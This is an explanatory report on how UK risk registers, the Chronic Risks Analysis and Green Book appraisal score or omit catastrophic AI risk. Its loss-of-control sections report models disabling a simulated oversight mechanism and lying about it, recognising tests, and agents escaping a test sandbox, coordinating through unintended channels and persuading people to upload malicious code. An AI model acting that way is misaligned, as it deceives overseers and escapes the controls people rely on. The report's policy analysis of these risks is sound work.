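# How national risk registers and budgeting methods handle speculative catastrophic AI risk

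## What do risk registers and budget appraisals do, and why is AI catastrophe a hard case?

A national risk register is a government's published list of the most serious dangers to the country, usually with scores for how likely each one is and how much harm it would do. In a budget appraisal, officials set out the options for a department's proposed spending, value the costs and benefits of each, and advise ministers on which is worth funding. Governments built both tools around dangers such as floods, epidemics and road accidents. They now have to decide how to handle a more unusual danger, the possibility that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could kill people on a vast scale or pass permanently out of human control.

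In February 2026 an MP asked whether the next edition of the UK's register would include loss-of-control scenarios. The Cabinet Office minister Dan Jarvis replied in a written answer, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), that they were in a separate AI risk register, which the science department keeps. In June the White House's *National Resilience Strategy* (2026) announced a National Risk Register for the United States and asked for "realistic assessments rather than extreme, speculative, or fantastical scenarios", without specifying which scenarios those were.

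### Ranking dangers and paying to prevent them

Ranking dangers and deciding what to spend on them are separate jobs, done by different people. In Britain, the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of government, is responsible for the ranking. Its COBR Directorate leads the wider system of preparing for and responding to crises. The full ranking, the National Security Risk Assessment (NSRA), is secret. The public version, the National Risk Register (NRR), has 95 entries, according to the UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026).

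*The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (Cabinet Office, 2026) sets out how the government assesses risks. Each risk belongs to the department that deals with the subject day to day, which estimates how likely the event is within the next two to five years and how bad it would be. A panel of technical and scientific experts with an independent chair then reviews the estimate. Officials use the results to plan for floods, pandemics, terrorist attacks and war, but the procedure does not allocate money.

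The Treasury, the UK's finance ministry, requires departments to develop every spending proposal using the *Green Book* (2026), the government's appraisal manual (*Treasury approvals process for projects and programmes*). Under the *Green Book*, officials start from an objective that ministers have already chosen, draw up a long list of ways to reach it, and cut that to a short list. They then do a cost–benefit analysis of each remaining option, estimating its costs and benefits to UK society as a whole, in pounds where possible, and giving future amounts less weight than present ones. Regulations also go through this analysis, so a rule that made AI companies test their systems for dangerous abilities would need a similar appraisal.

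Neither budget appraisal nor the risk register settles how to divide money between different dangers. Under the Green Book, appraisal provides advice but does not set objectives or take decisions, and the government fixes the overall level of spending separately and earlier. Officials may use a benefit-cost ratio to compare different ways of meeting one objective, but not to compare proposals with different objectives. An appraiser can therefore work out which of three flood barriers is the best value, but may not use the ratio to choose between flood barriers and AI safety research. The register scores the dangers but does not estimate the cost of reducing them, so ministers have to make that choice.

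Risk registers and budget appraisals both need probabilities. A department needs a likelihood to place a risk in the register, and an appraiser needs one to calculate an expected loss, which is the size of a loss multiplied by its probability. The Treasury acknowledges in the Green Book that estimating probabilities is "often challenging and subjective". It suggests using historical data where they exist, such as the daily number of people using a service. It asks officials to give rare and extreme outcomes proportionate attention and warns that the usual statistical ranges often miss them. Its example is a pandemic, for which the historical record is far better than anything available for AI.

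### How well the evidence supports an estimate

Two risk estimates can give similar probabilities but have very different support. The quality of that support is the estimate's evidential standing. It is strongest for floods, where estimates draw on records of past events, weaker for large asteroids, where they rely on tested models, and weakest for AI catastrophe, where they rely only on argument and expert judgement.

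Floods are at the top because England has them often enough for hydrologists to count them. The UK government estimates that 6.3 million properties there are in areas at risk. Its planning scenario for a severe river flood specifies two weeks of flooding in a large urban area and several weeks without electricity or telecommunications. The Environment Agency projects that the number of properties at risk could reach 8 million by 2050. Climate change makes past floods an imperfect guide, but the projection starts from a long series of measured floods and can be checked against new ones each winter.

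The evidence on large asteroid strikes is indirect. Written history contains no strike that would kill millions, so the evidence comes from craters and other geological traces, telescope surveys and physics. NASA (2026), in briefing material for a hypothetical impact, estimates the likelihood and severity of a strike, with large uncertainties about the object's size, where it would land and the damage it would do. Astronomers can reduce many of these uncertainties with further observations. In February 2025 they put the chance that asteroid 2024 YR4 would hit Earth in 2032 as high as about 3 per cent, but new observations brought the figure close to zero within days. *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026* (Global Challenges Foundation, 2025) treats an impact as preventable, given vigilance and enough warning.

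AI catastrophe is a hard case because it has never happened and nobody has tested a model of it against observations. The evidence consists of arguments about how advanced systems might behave, the judgements of experts who disagree widely, some laboratory experiments and a few early incidents. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, assessed six global threats, including asteroids and AI, but undertook to estimate likelihood only "where feasible". In its letter *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), the House of Commons science committee asked the minister for AI about an incident in July 2026, in which agents (AI programs that carry out tasks on their own) built by OpenAI escaped the limits of a test. Investigators can learn a good deal from such an escape about how oversight fails, but they cannot use it to calculate a yearly rate of catastrophes.

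Catastrophic AI risk is speculative, meaning that estimates of its likelihood rest mainly on argument and expert judgement. A speculative risk may still be real and large. Even a good historical record does not guarantee that planners will anticipate the right threat. Britain had a long history of epidemics to draw on before Covid-19, but its worst-case scenario for a pandemic still assumed influenza, as the Cabinet Office acknowledges.

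### Low probabilities and unknown ones

The probability of an AI catastrophe is unknown, which causes different problems from the low probability of a high-impact event like an asteroid strike. Some invented figures illustrate the difference.

Suppose an event would kill a million people, and everyone agrees that its chance in the coming year is one in 10,000. The expected loss is 100 lives. People may still disagree about values, such as what prevention is worth or whether a disaster that kills many people at once deserves extra weight, but they agree on the expected loss. Now take an equally deadly event to which one careful expert gives a chance of one in 100 and another gives one in a million. The expected loss is either 10,000 lives or one. Averaging the two opinions doesn't settle the matter, because the result varies fiftyfold with the choice of average. The ordinary mean is about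 one in 200, which makes the expected loss about 5,000 lives. The geometric mean, which averages the orders of magnitude, is one in 10,000, which makes the expected loss 100 lives, the same as in the first case.

The absence of an AI catastrophe so far does little to narrow the range of plausible probabilities. General-purpose chatbots reached the public in late 2022. If the yearly chance of catastrophe had been as high as one in 50 since then, the world would still have had a 92 per cent chance of getting through four years without one, compared with nearly 100 per cent if the risk were tiny.

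Analysts call a situation deeply uncertain when experts cannot agree on the probabilities or on the model that would give them. *Extinction of the human species*, an academic review of possible causes, says its field is deeply uncertain because extinction would require events that are very rare in history or unprecedented. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2024) compared the methods researchers use to quantify existential hazards and found no single best one. They favour wider use of structured procedures such as the Delphi technique, in which experts give estimates, see a summary of their colleagues' answers and revise their own over several rounds. Such procedures can remove careless errors and deference to the most outspoken expert, but they cannot supply evidence that none of the experts has.

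In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology in Washington, Lohn (2026) argues that policymakers can ask experts for things other than probabilities, and that risk analysts have other tools for handling uncertainty. He accepts that experts' best guesses may be the best evidence for now about "p(doom)", slang for the probability of an AI apocalypse.

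The difference also affects what is worth funding. Where a probability is low and well known, another study will seldom change the decision. Where it is unknown, learning more about it has value of its own, and the UK government recommends research, evaluations of earlier schemes and pilot studies to reduce uncertainty in an appraisal. That advice suits a job-training scheme better than AI catastrophe, because nobody can pilot a catastrophe and researchers can study only the steps that might lead to one.

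### The routes to AI catastrophe

AI catastrophe means mass death or lasting loss of human control caused by advanced AI, whether through misuse, accident or systems acting against human intentions. Writers differ on the threshold. In *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, Chin (2025) sets it at several million deaths or severe disruption of the global social and political order. Chin also says that people who warn of extinction from AI are mostly vague and rarely explain step by step how today's systems could lead there. This makes the risk hard to put in a register, because the people who keep it need a scenario before they can score a risk. The broadest survey of what researchers know is the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, in which Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) reviewed the evidence up to December 2025 with advisers from more than 30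 countries and international organisations.

The gravest misuse worry is that AI could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon. Researchers can measure part of this risk. OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94 per cent of domain experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory protocols. In one recent trial, AI systems without safeguards helped people substantially more than the internet alone on stand-in tasks for acquiring a biological weapon. Earlier trials found small effects or none, but they had few participants and used weaker models. In 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make such weapons. How much AI raises the chance of an actual attack remains unknown. An attacker would still need equipment, regulated materials and practical skill, and researchers often test harmless substitutes, such as growing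 low-risk bacteria, because laws and treaties limit what they may try.

AI accidents can happen without anyone intending harm. Bengio and colleagues describe systems that fabricate information, write faulty code and give misleading advice, and they regard agents as the greater hazard because an agent's mistake can do harm before a person can step in. Agents that run on the same model may also fail in the same way at once. Small failures are common and well documented, but evidence about linked failures in systems in use is limited, and no accident so far has come near the scale of a catastrophe.

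Loss of control means that AI systems act outside human control and people cannot readily regain it. Bengio and colleagues name three conditions for it: systems must be able to undermine human control, they must tend to use that ability harmfully, and people must deploy them with the access needed to do so. Laboratory evidence mostly concerns the first condition. When researchers told models to reach a goal "at all costs", the models disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about it. Leading models have also begun to recognise when they are being tested, which makes the tests less informative. However, models could not reliably complete the steps needed to copy themselves and keep running, such as passing a cloud-computing provider's identity checks, and agents lost track of what they were doing on long tasks. Bengio and colleagues concluded that current systems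 could not bring about a loss of control.

AI agents now often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more, and in July OpenAI's agents escaped the limits of their test. Neither shows that an AI system could resist a determined effort to shut it down. Experts remain split between those who find even human extinction plausible and those who think that AI will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch the danger in time. They disagree about what future systems will be able to do, how those systems will tend to behave and where people will use them. A department that had to enter loss of control in a register would need to turn that disagreement into a likelihood for the next two to five years.

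## How does a national risk register turn a danger into a score?

The UK government publishes most of its scoring method, including the number of deaths that separates one impact score from the next. Officials apply the same method to a heatwave, a bank failure and a nuclear accident. They write down one version of the event, estimate how likely that version is, score the harm it would do and submit the result to outside experts.

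### One scenario for each danger

Officials first ask experts in government, universities and industry which dangers could do substantial harm on a national scale. According to the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology* (2023), they aim for a representative range of risks rather than a complete list, so that planners can prepare for the consequences that many emergencies share.

The department that owns a risk then writes its reasonable worst-case scenario, which is the worst plausible version of the event, excluding highly unlikely variations. The likelihood and impact scores both apply to this scenario and not to the danger in general, so a score for river flooding describes one particular flood.

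The UK government's *National Risk Register* (2025) describes its pandemic scenario in detail. A respiratory disease makes half the population of about 67 million ill. Of those with symptoms, 4 per cent need hospital care and 2.5 per cent die, which comes to about 1.34 million hospital patients and up to 840,000 deaths. The scenario assumes that neither the government nor the public manages to slow the disease, so it describes the burden that planners would try to reduce, not the outcome they expect. A page of the classified assessment released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) has the same figures, so in this case at least the public version closely follows the classified one.

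A badly chosen scenario can do more damage than a wrong score, as the reliance on influenza before Covid-19 showed. In a January 2023 Lords debate (Parallel Parliament, 2023), a peer recalled officials advising that a coronavirus pandemic might cause up to 100 deaths. By the time of the debate, the toll was about 211,000. The pandemic entry now lists variations on its main scenario, including a new coronavirus and a new sexually transmitted infection.

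The Royal Academy of Engineering reviewed the 2019 method for the Cabinet Office and found, in *Building resilience*, that scoring a single scenario can hide the cumulative risk of a danger that may take many forms. If a danger could take ten equally bad forms, each with an independent 2 per cent chance, a department that scored only one would report 2 per cent, when the chance of at least one happening is about 18 per cent. Scores for AI catastrophe are open to this error because it could happen in several ways. Departments can write extra scenarios where the versions of a risk differ greatly in impact or need different planning, which is why coastal, river and surface-water floods have separate entries.

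### Likelihood

The department next estimates the chance that its scenario will happen at least once within a set period. The period is five years for accidents and natural hazards, and officials base these estimates on data, modelling and expert analysis. It is two years for malicious acts such as terrorism and cyber attacks because, according to the UK government, those threats can change much more quickly. Analysts judge what attackers intend, what they are able to do and how vulnerable their targets are, then combine these judgements into a single percentage.

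A risk gets separate scores for likelihood and impact, each from 1 to 5, so it can score 1 for likelihood and 5 for impact.

| Score | Likelihood within the period | Deaths | Economic cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | under 0.2% | 1–8 | millions of pounds |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | 9–40 | tens of millions |
| 3 | 1–5% | 41–200 | hundreds of millions |
| 4 | 5–25% | 201–1,000 | billions |
| 5 | over 25% | over 1,000 | tens of billions |

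Each boundary between likelihood bands is five times the one below it. The highest band starts at only 25 per cent because all the scenarios in the assessment are fairly improbable, and an evenly divided scale from 0 to 100 per cent would put most of them in its lowest fifth.

The score depends on the period assessed, which is five years for accidents and two for attacks. A danger with a steady 0.08 per cent chance of occurring each year has a 0.4 per cent chance over five years and a 0.16 per cent chance over two, so it would score 2 as an accident and 1 as an attack. Officials nevertheless plot both kinds of risk on one chart and treat the scores as comparable. This could matter for AI, because an AI-assisted biological attack would fall under the two-year rule and an accidental loss of control presumably under the five-year one.

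The 2019 assessment judged every risk over one year, using the same percentage boundaries as now. A rare, steady hazard is almost five times as likely to occur over five years as over one, so the longer period alone would raise its likelihood score by about one point.

### Impact

Officials score the scenario from 0 to 5 on each of seven dimensions. Human welfare covers deaths, injuries, illness and people who need shelter. Behavioural impact covers changes in how people act and public outrage. The others are essential services, the economy, the environment, security (including the police, the armed forces and the borders) and international relations.

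They then combine the seven scores into one. The 2025 edition gives no formula, but the UK government says in its guide to the 2026 edition that the most severe consequences drive the result. An event that killed few people could therefore reach the top score by shutting down essential services.

The current edition gives sample thresholds only for deaths, casualties and economic cost. The 2020 edition, which the Royal Academy of Engineering reproduces, also gave others. An event at its highest level might force 100,000 people to leave their homes over three days, deprive 40 per cent of the population of health and care services for 30 days, or cut off electricity nationally for any length of time. The Cabinet Office presented these as indications of scale, not as conditions an event had to meet.

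Departments mainly count harm within the UK, even when the event happens abroad. On the 2026 chart, a nuclear miscalculation "not involving the UK or its allies" has an impact score of 4 and a likelihood of 1–5 per cent. This puts it in the same box as heatwaves and coastal, river and surface-water flooding, however many people might die in the countries involved.

### Expert challenge and confidence

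Outside experts from government, industry, charities, universities and local emergency planning then review the department's work. They correct or add to the evidence, point out uncertainties and try to remove inconsistencies, so that a score of 4 for a cyber attack means roughly the same as a 4 for a drought. For the 2022 assessment, the Cabinet Office set up some groups for themes, such as cyber attacks, and others for kinds of impact, such as damage to essential services. Secrecy limits this review. The Royal Academy of Engineering noted that security restrictions can separate the people who analyse a threat from those who would have to respond to it.

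Each score also gets a confidence rating, which reflects the quality of the evidence, the assumptions behind the analysis and outside events that could change the result. The register plots each risk as a dot on a grid of likelihood against impact, with lines extending from the dot to show the uncertainty. For example, Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK’s National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* reports that the digital outage risk officials added in 2026 has a likelihood from 1 per cent to over 25 per cent and an impact from moderate to catastrophic.

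The confidence rating reflects the strength of the evidence about a risk. The Royal Academy of Engineering found that likelihood was especially hard to estimate for malicious threats and for events that had never occurred. Impact was also hard to estimate, because it is difficult to extrapolate from well-recorded events to larger ones that have not yet happened. Even when confidence is low, a department must still choose a score. If experts' yearly estimates ran from one in 100 to one in a million, the five-year chances would be about 5 per cent and 0.0005 per cent, which would score 3 and 1. A line across columns 1 to 3 would show the experts' disagreement but understate it, because the lowest column alone would cover a 400-fold range, from 0.0005 to 0.2 per cent.

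Official bodies can disagree even about how likely a pandemic is. The UK Health Security Agency's (UKHSA) *Health Security Risk Assessment* (2025) builds reasonable worst-case scenarios for health threats over the same five-year period as the national register. It puts the chance of an influenza or new coronavirus pandemic above 25 per cent, according to GB News' *Pandemic odds top 25% as UKHSA flags respiratory infections as biggest threat*, while the national register gives its pandemic scenario 5–25 per cent. The agency may have had a milder, and therefore likelier, pandemic in mind.

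### From the 2025 edition to the 2026 edition

The government published the 2025 edition in January 2025 and the next in July 2026. Both editions use the same likelihood bands and the same two periods, and the descriptions of new risks in 2026 use the same impact thresholds. Officials now reassess risks continuously instead of carrying out a full assessment about every two years.

The 2026 update to Britain's National Risk Register changed the entries more than the method. According to the Cabinet Office's *Risk of democratic interference added to National Risk Register* (2026), officials added seven risks, including interference in the democratic process and cyber attacks on data centres, water systems and the police. They removed one, the disruption of Russian gas supplies, on which Britain had come to rely less, bringing the total from 89 to 95.

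On the UK's 2025 chart, a failure of water infrastructure or loss of drinking water had an impact score of 1, the lowest possible. In 2026 it has a 5, the highest. The government attributes the change to further analysis, which found much more significant effects on essential services than officials had expected. Water supply is a familiar system that engineers can model in detail, and its score still changed this much within 18 months, so the first score for an AI catastrophe is unlikely to be more stable.

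Readers of the public chart also see less than officials do. The government omits some highly sensitive matters and plots others in groups, at the average of each group's scores. A group's dot may therefore sit lower than its most dangerous scenario would on its own.

### How the scales treat extreme events

The top impact score, 5, covers any event that would kill more than 1,000 people in the UK, with no upper limit. The thresholds between scores are 8, 40, 200 and 1,000 deaths, each five times the one before. If the scale continued at that rate, the pandemic's 840,000 deaths would score 9 and the death of everyone in the country would score 11. Both currently score 5, the same as an accident that kills 1,001 people.

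The lowest likelihood score has no lower limit. A danger with a one-in-600 chance of happening over five years and one with a one-in-a-billion chance both score 1. Officials would need about nine more columns to separate them if they kept the scale's fivefold steps. This hardly matters for ordinary emergencies, since an event that would kill 50 people can safely be ignored if its chance is one in a billion. But for an event that could kill millions, the difference determines whether it deserves substantial funding.

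Many extreme events never get a score, because departments drop highly unlikely versions of a danger when they write the scenario. A hypothetical danger might have a 10 per cent chance of killing 1,000 people and a 0.1 per cent chance of killing 10 million. The expected loss is 100 lives from the milder version and 10,000 from the severe one. A department that kept only the milder version would have a plausible, useful scenario for its emergency planners, but would leave out 99 per cent of the expected loss.

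The published method does not put a percentage on "highly unlikely". On the intelligence agencies' standard yardstick for such phrases, which the government uses to score malicious risks, the phrase means a chance of 5–25 per cent. Departments cannot intend that meaning when they write scenarios, because the pandemic is in that band and several entries are far less likely. The 2025 chart puts a large passenger ship accident and an explosion at a major industrial site below 0.2 per cent. Each department judges how unlikely a scenario to choose, and the experts can challenge its choice.

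The 2025 entry for an accidental release of a dangerous pathogen from a laboratory shows the effect of that judgement. It has the lowest likelihood score and an impact score of 2, which corresponds to between 9 and 40 deaths. A release that started a pandemic would belong at the top of the impact scale. Officials must have either excluded that scenario as too unlikely or left it to the pandemic entry, which applies regardless of where the disease came from.

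### A worked example

Suppose an event has a 0.1 per cent chance of killing everyone in the UK within the next five years. In a population of 67 million, the expected loss is 67,000 lives. If a department entered this event as a separate risk, the event would score 1 for likelihood and 5 for impact.

The register's pandemic scenario scores 4 for likelihood, which means a 5–25 per cent chance, and 5 for impact. Multiplying its 840,000 deaths by that range gives an expected loss of 42,000 to 210,000 lives. The table also includes a much less likely version of the pandemic and an invented industrial accident.

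| Event | Chance in five years | Deaths in the UK | Expected loss (lives) | Likelihood score | Impact score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The register's pandemic scenario | 5–25% | up to 840,000 | 42,000–210,000 | 4 | 5 |
| Invented event that kills everyone | 0.1% | 67 million | 67,000 | 1 | 5 |
| The same event, one chance in a million | 0.0001% | 67 million | 67 | 1 | 5 |
| Invented industrial accident | 0.15% | 1,500 | about 2 | 1 | 5 |

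The event that kills everyone has an expected loss within the pandemic's range, yet it is three columns away from the pandemic and in the same box as an industrial accident whose expected loss is about 30,000 times smaller. To be in the pandemic's column, it would need a likelihood of at least 5 per cent. Its expected loss would then be more than 3 million lives, about 16 times the pandemic's upper figure.

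The pandemic estimate is rough. The figure of 840,000 deaths is for a pandemic that nothing slows, and in practice vaccines, treatment and changes in behaviour would save many people. But the figure leaves out milder pandemics, which would add to the expected loss. Halving the death toll would give an expected loss of 21,000 to 105,000 lives, a range that still includes 67,000.

Departments count mainly domestic harm, so the invented event would get the same scores even if it killed everyone in the world. The expected loss would then be about 8 million lives.

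### What the scores are for

The Cabinet Office calls the register "a planning tool" to help professionals prepare, and says it is not meant as a prediction. The government also does not present the chart as a ranking of expected loss. Officials accept that no assessment can identify every risk, so they use the scenarios to work out which consequences many emergencies would share, such as mass casualties, contaminated land or the loss of power and water. They then build up stockpiles and response teams that could deal with those consequences whatever the cause.

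The missing upper limit does little harm for that purpose. A local planner needs to know that a pandemic could overwhelm hospitals and mortuaries, and would prepare in much the same way for a disease that killed 500,000 people as for one that killed a million. Leaving out the most extreme scenarios is also defensible, since a council that planned for the death of the whole population would waste its effort. The approach can also work for dangers nobody foresaw. A hospital with spare generators can cope with a power cut whether a storm, a foreign state or an AI system caused it.

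But officials also use the scores to set priorities. In its 2026 guide, the UK government says that consistent scales let planners and businesses compare threats accurately and "prioritise their actions", and it uses likelihood and impact to draw up its list of the country's most significant risks. The Royal Academy of Engineering found that the 2019 assessment was meant partly to compare risks and help allocate resources effectively. The scores are a poor guide for both purposes because a single box can hold expected losses of 2 lives and of 67,000.

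Planning for common consequences also assumes that people will still be able to respond and recover. Stockpiles and emergency teams would help after an AI-assisted cyber attack or an engineered epidemic, but they would be of little use if people had permanently lost control of powerful AI systems or if nobody had survived. In those cases, a government can only act beforehand. The chart does not test this assumption, because it covers only acute risks, which are discrete events that need an emergency response. The government assesses chronic risks, including AI, by a separate method.

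## Where does AI catastrophe appear in the UK's risk assessments?

The register's chart does not plot AI because the government classes it as a chronic risk, a long-running challenge that erodes the economy, security or way of life. The published assessments list AI, without a score, among the country's long-term challenges, and treat it as something that can worsen scored risks such as cyber attacks. Neither treatment covers loss of control. The government has scenarios for that in a separate AI risk register, which ministers have described only in outline.

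### The register's entries from 2023 to 2026

AI first appeared in the National Risk Register in 2023, Tech Monitor reported. That edition described AI's implications as spanning chronic and acute risks. In his foreword, Deputy Prime Minister Dowden wrote that technologies such as AI brought opportunities and "a number of risks". Critics accused ministers of not knowing how to respond.

In the same edition, officials separated chronic risks from the acute ones they scored. The Cabinet Office said this made the register easier for emergency planners to use, and that chronic risks needed their own process, which the government was still setting up. Officials therefore classed AI as a chronic risk about two years before they had a method for assessing such risks.

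The January 2025 edition covered all the chronic risks in two pages, with a few lines on AI and no score for it. The UK Government published the new method that July in its *Chronic Risks Analysis*, which has a four-page entry on AI.

The UK government's guide to the July 2026 edition still lists "the evolving impact of artificial intelligence" as a chronic risk, alongside climate change and antimicrobial resistance. Under the heading "technology and AI", it explains three of the new acute risks, a digital outage and two kinds of disruption to data infrastructure, one caused by a cyber attack. The guide mentions AI mainly as an aid to attackers, because it can automate cyber attacks and let less skilled people launch them. Defence Online (2026) likewise reported that AI was making such attacks more sophisticated and common. None of the new risks in the guide concerns loss of control over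 AI, and AI is not on its list of the country's most significant risks.

Several of the 2026 changes followed real events. Officials added the digital outage risk after the global IT failure of July 2024 and the water cyber attack risk after reported attacks on the water sector. They also revised the power-cut assessment after the 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal. Updating the register after events keeps it close to the evidence, but works badly for a danger whose first full occurrence might be irreversible.

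The guide does provide one formal way for AI to affect the scores. At every update of the classified assessment and the public register, the department responsible for an acute risk must provide evidence of how chronic risks, including AI, worsen it. For example, the department responsible for the biological attack scenario should consider whether AI makes an attack more likely or more deadly.

The public chart would often not show the result. If AI raised the chance of such an attack within two years from 1.2 to 4.8 per cent, the chance would quadruple but the likelihood score would still be 3. The requirement also applies only to listed events that AI could worsen. An AI system that shut down data centres would resemble one of the new entries, but a lasting loss of control would not obviously fit any entry.

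### What the Chronic Risks Analysis includes and omits

The Cabinet Office and the Government Office for Science produced the analysis, which identifies 26 chronic risks, from terrorism to skills shortages. Its AI entry focuses on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, and mostly covers existing harms or extensions of them.

The entry covers biased training data that leads to unfair decisions, attackers who corrupt that data, and the use of personal and copyrighted material. It also covers convincing disinformation, fraud, child sexual abuse images and easier cyber attacks. The economic risks it lists include disruption to jobs, especially repetitive work in finance and insurance, along with lower income tax revenue, greater global inequality and higher energy use. It also lists benefits, such as new drugs and higher productivity.

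The entry comes closest to describing catastrophe in two places. A diagram linking AI to other risks includes a short note that frontier AI "may be used to design bioweapons" and connects this to the register's chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks. The note does not estimate how much AI would help an attacker or how many people might die. The entry's longer-term uncertainties also include an AI arms race that would make global agreement on misuse harder to reach.

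The entry does not mention loss of control or mass death. The closest it comes to loss of control is a remark in its definition that rapid advances could outpace safety measures. Officials did not mark the omission as a gap. By contrast, they counted end-to-end encryption among the 26 risks but withheld its assessment, noting that the implications were under review.

Within months of publication, ministers and officials were openly discussing the missing danger. In October 2025 the head of MI5, the domestic security service, spoke about autonomous systems that might evade human oversight. Asked about the speech, Lord Hanson, a Home Office minister, said that misuse or loss of control of AI "poses serious risks". Baroness Lloyd said for the government that November that it must take the possibility of superintelligence seriously. She included loss of control in the remit of the AI Security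 Institute, the government body that tests advanced models. In a Lords exchange reproduced by Westminster Brief, a peer quoted the institute's warning of a "catastrophic, irreversible loss of control" in the worst case. The Chronic Risks Analysis lists the institute among its mitigations for AI risk but does not mention its work on loss of control.

The entry has also quickly become outdated. It describes AI that can write text, pass exams and make images, but does not discuss agents. The AI minister reported in *Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026) that the length of cyber tasks leading models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024, and that most recent models had beaten that trend. Even if it only doubled every five months, the length would have grown more than tenfold between July 2025 and the end of 2026. The government calls the analysis a snapshot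 and plans a new one before the end of this Parliament, which could run until 2029.

### Why chronic risks have no probabilities

The government says that the "systemic and enduring nature" of chronic risks makes the usual probability-based assessments less effective. This is a good reason in many cases. Climate change, for example, is already under way, so a planner would learn nothing from a percentage chance that it will "happen" within five years.

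Officials instead gather published evidence and ask experts in government and universities to challenge it. They then consider how the risk might develop, using existing government scenarios or holding workshops where none exist. Finally, they map which chronic and acute risks are most likely to affect one another.

The government encourages readers to do a similar exercise. A group picks several chronic risks, perhaps at random, and writes short scenarios in which they combine. It chooses the most challenging scenario, follows its consequences, possibly for 20 years or more, and agrees on the three most important responses. In the government's example, criminals use AI to design ransomware while a shortage of skilled staff leaves firms unable to defend themselves.

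This method should suit a speculative risk better than the register's method because it does not require a probability, and its instructions recommend starting with a session in which participants reject nothing as too improbable. Officials could have included loss of control without settling the dispute over its likelihood, so the lack of a defensible probability does not explain the omission.

Other instructions could have the opposite effect. Organisers are told to steer discussion away from "overly utopian or dystopian perspectives", because the future will probably be a mixture of good and bad, as the present is. This is sensible advice for a workshop on supply chains, but in a workshop on AI it could lead participants to drop the extreme outcomes that would account for most of the expected loss.

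The method also gives no basis for comparing risks. AI and plant pests each get four pages, and neither has a score for likelihood or impact. A minister could not tell from the analysis which the government considers more dangerous, or whether either deserves more attention than a flood. An appraiser could not use it to calculate an expected loss either.

The government's reason for not giving probabilities for chronic risks fits some AI risks better than others. It fits bias and job losses, which are systemic and enduring. It fits less well for an epidemic that someone started with AI's help, which would either happen within a given period or not, like the biological attacks that officials already score. For loss of control, the main difficulty is weak evidence, since the House of Lords Library describes the routes to it as theoretical. That could justify a low-confidence score or no score,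 but it is a different reason from the government's.

### The departmental AI risk register

The AI Risk Register, which includes loss of control, began in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. In autumn 2023 the department set up a Central AI Risk Function, a team of policymakers and AI experts, to identify, assess and prepare for AI risks. One of the team's main jobs was to develop and maintain the register. Feryal Clark, a minister in the department, told MPs in September 2024 that the register helped the government to track these risks and "reduce their impact and likelihood". This suggests that officials consider both impact and likelihood, but she did not describe a scale or method for assessing them.

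Ministers originally intended to publish the register. In February 2024 the previous government promised targeted consultations on it from that spring (Parallel Parliament, 2024). An MP soon asked how many risks it contained, and the department gave no number but said that publication would begin in spring 2024 (Parallel Parliament, 2024). The government changed that July. When a peer asked about the plan in December, the science minister, Lord Vallance, said only that the new government was considering how best to engage the public on AI risks.

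In the February 2026 answer that disclosed the loss-of-control scenarios, Jarvis also said that the register covered the full range of AI risks to national security, defence, the economy and society. He did not say how many scenarios there were, how severe or likely officials thought they were, or whether the register fed into the classified NSRA.

Other answers were similarly incomplete. An MP asked how the science department defined loss of control and whether other departments used the same definition. Narayan, then a junior minister in the department, replied in March 2026 that many experts took the possibility seriously and described research into it, but gave no definition. When asked whether current risk modelling for frontier AI was adequate, he described the AI Security Institute's work without answering the question.

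The register might still inform the NSRA, since departments could use it to show how AI worsens their own acute risks. The classified assessment may also contain scenarios that the government does not publish. But when asked about the national register, Jarvis pointed to a departmental document. If loss of control already had its own place in the national assessment, he could have said so without revealing details, although ministers are often more guarded than they need to be on security matters.

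Even the register's current owner is unclear. In July 2026 the prime minister broke up the science department. According to the UK Government's *Machinery of Government changes*, responsibility for AI strategy and the AI Security Institute moved to the Cabinet Office, while other functions went elsewhere. The fact sheet does not mention the Central AI Risk Function or its register. If they moved with AI strategy, the Cabinet Office now runs both the AI register and the NSRA, which would make the two easier to combine.

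### Chronic, acute or both?

Acute risks are sudden events and chronic risks do their damage gradually. AI dangers fall on both sides of that line.

| Danger | How it would develop | Where the UK assesses it |
|---|---|---|
| Bias, job losses, loss of trust | Gradually, over years | Chronic Risks Analysis |
| AI-assisted cyber attack | Suddenly | Register's cyber entries, with AI as an aggravating factor |
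| AI-assisted biological attack | Suddenly, with effects over months | Register's attack entries and a short note in the Chronic Risks Analysis |
| Loss of control through a breakout | Within hours or days | Departmental AI risk register |
| Loss of control through growing dependence | Gradually, over years | Possibly the same register |

The last row gives the best argument for classing even loss of control as a chronic risk. People might hand more and more decisions to AI systems until they could no longer take them back. No single event would call for an emergency response, so the scenario would not belong in a register of emergencies.

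Classing a risk as chronic does not normally keep related acute risks out of the register. Climate change is chronic, and the register scores the floods and heatwaves it worsens. The Chronic Risks Analysis covers changes in terrorism and cyber threats, while the register scores particular attacks. AI misuse fits this pattern because the register already includes the attacks it would assist. Loss of control does not fit, because it is missing from both the chronic entry on AI and the acute risks in the 2026 guide.

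The events of summer 2026 made the omission harder to defend. Narayan's September statement covered incidents reported by OpenAI, Anthropic and the AI Security Institute. In one, an agent used a previously unknown software flaw to escape an isolated test environment. In another, hundreds of agents coordinated over several days through channels nobody had intended them to use. Some agents tried to persuade people to do things for them, such as uploading malicious code. These were discrete events that developed over hours or days.

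Narayan also cautioned against reading too much into the incidents, because they all arose in testing or development, sometimes after researchers had deliberately weakened the safeguards. He said existing good security practice and thorough monitoring would almost certainly have prevented them. Even so, the incidents show that AI can fail suddenly, which is the defining feature of an acute risk.

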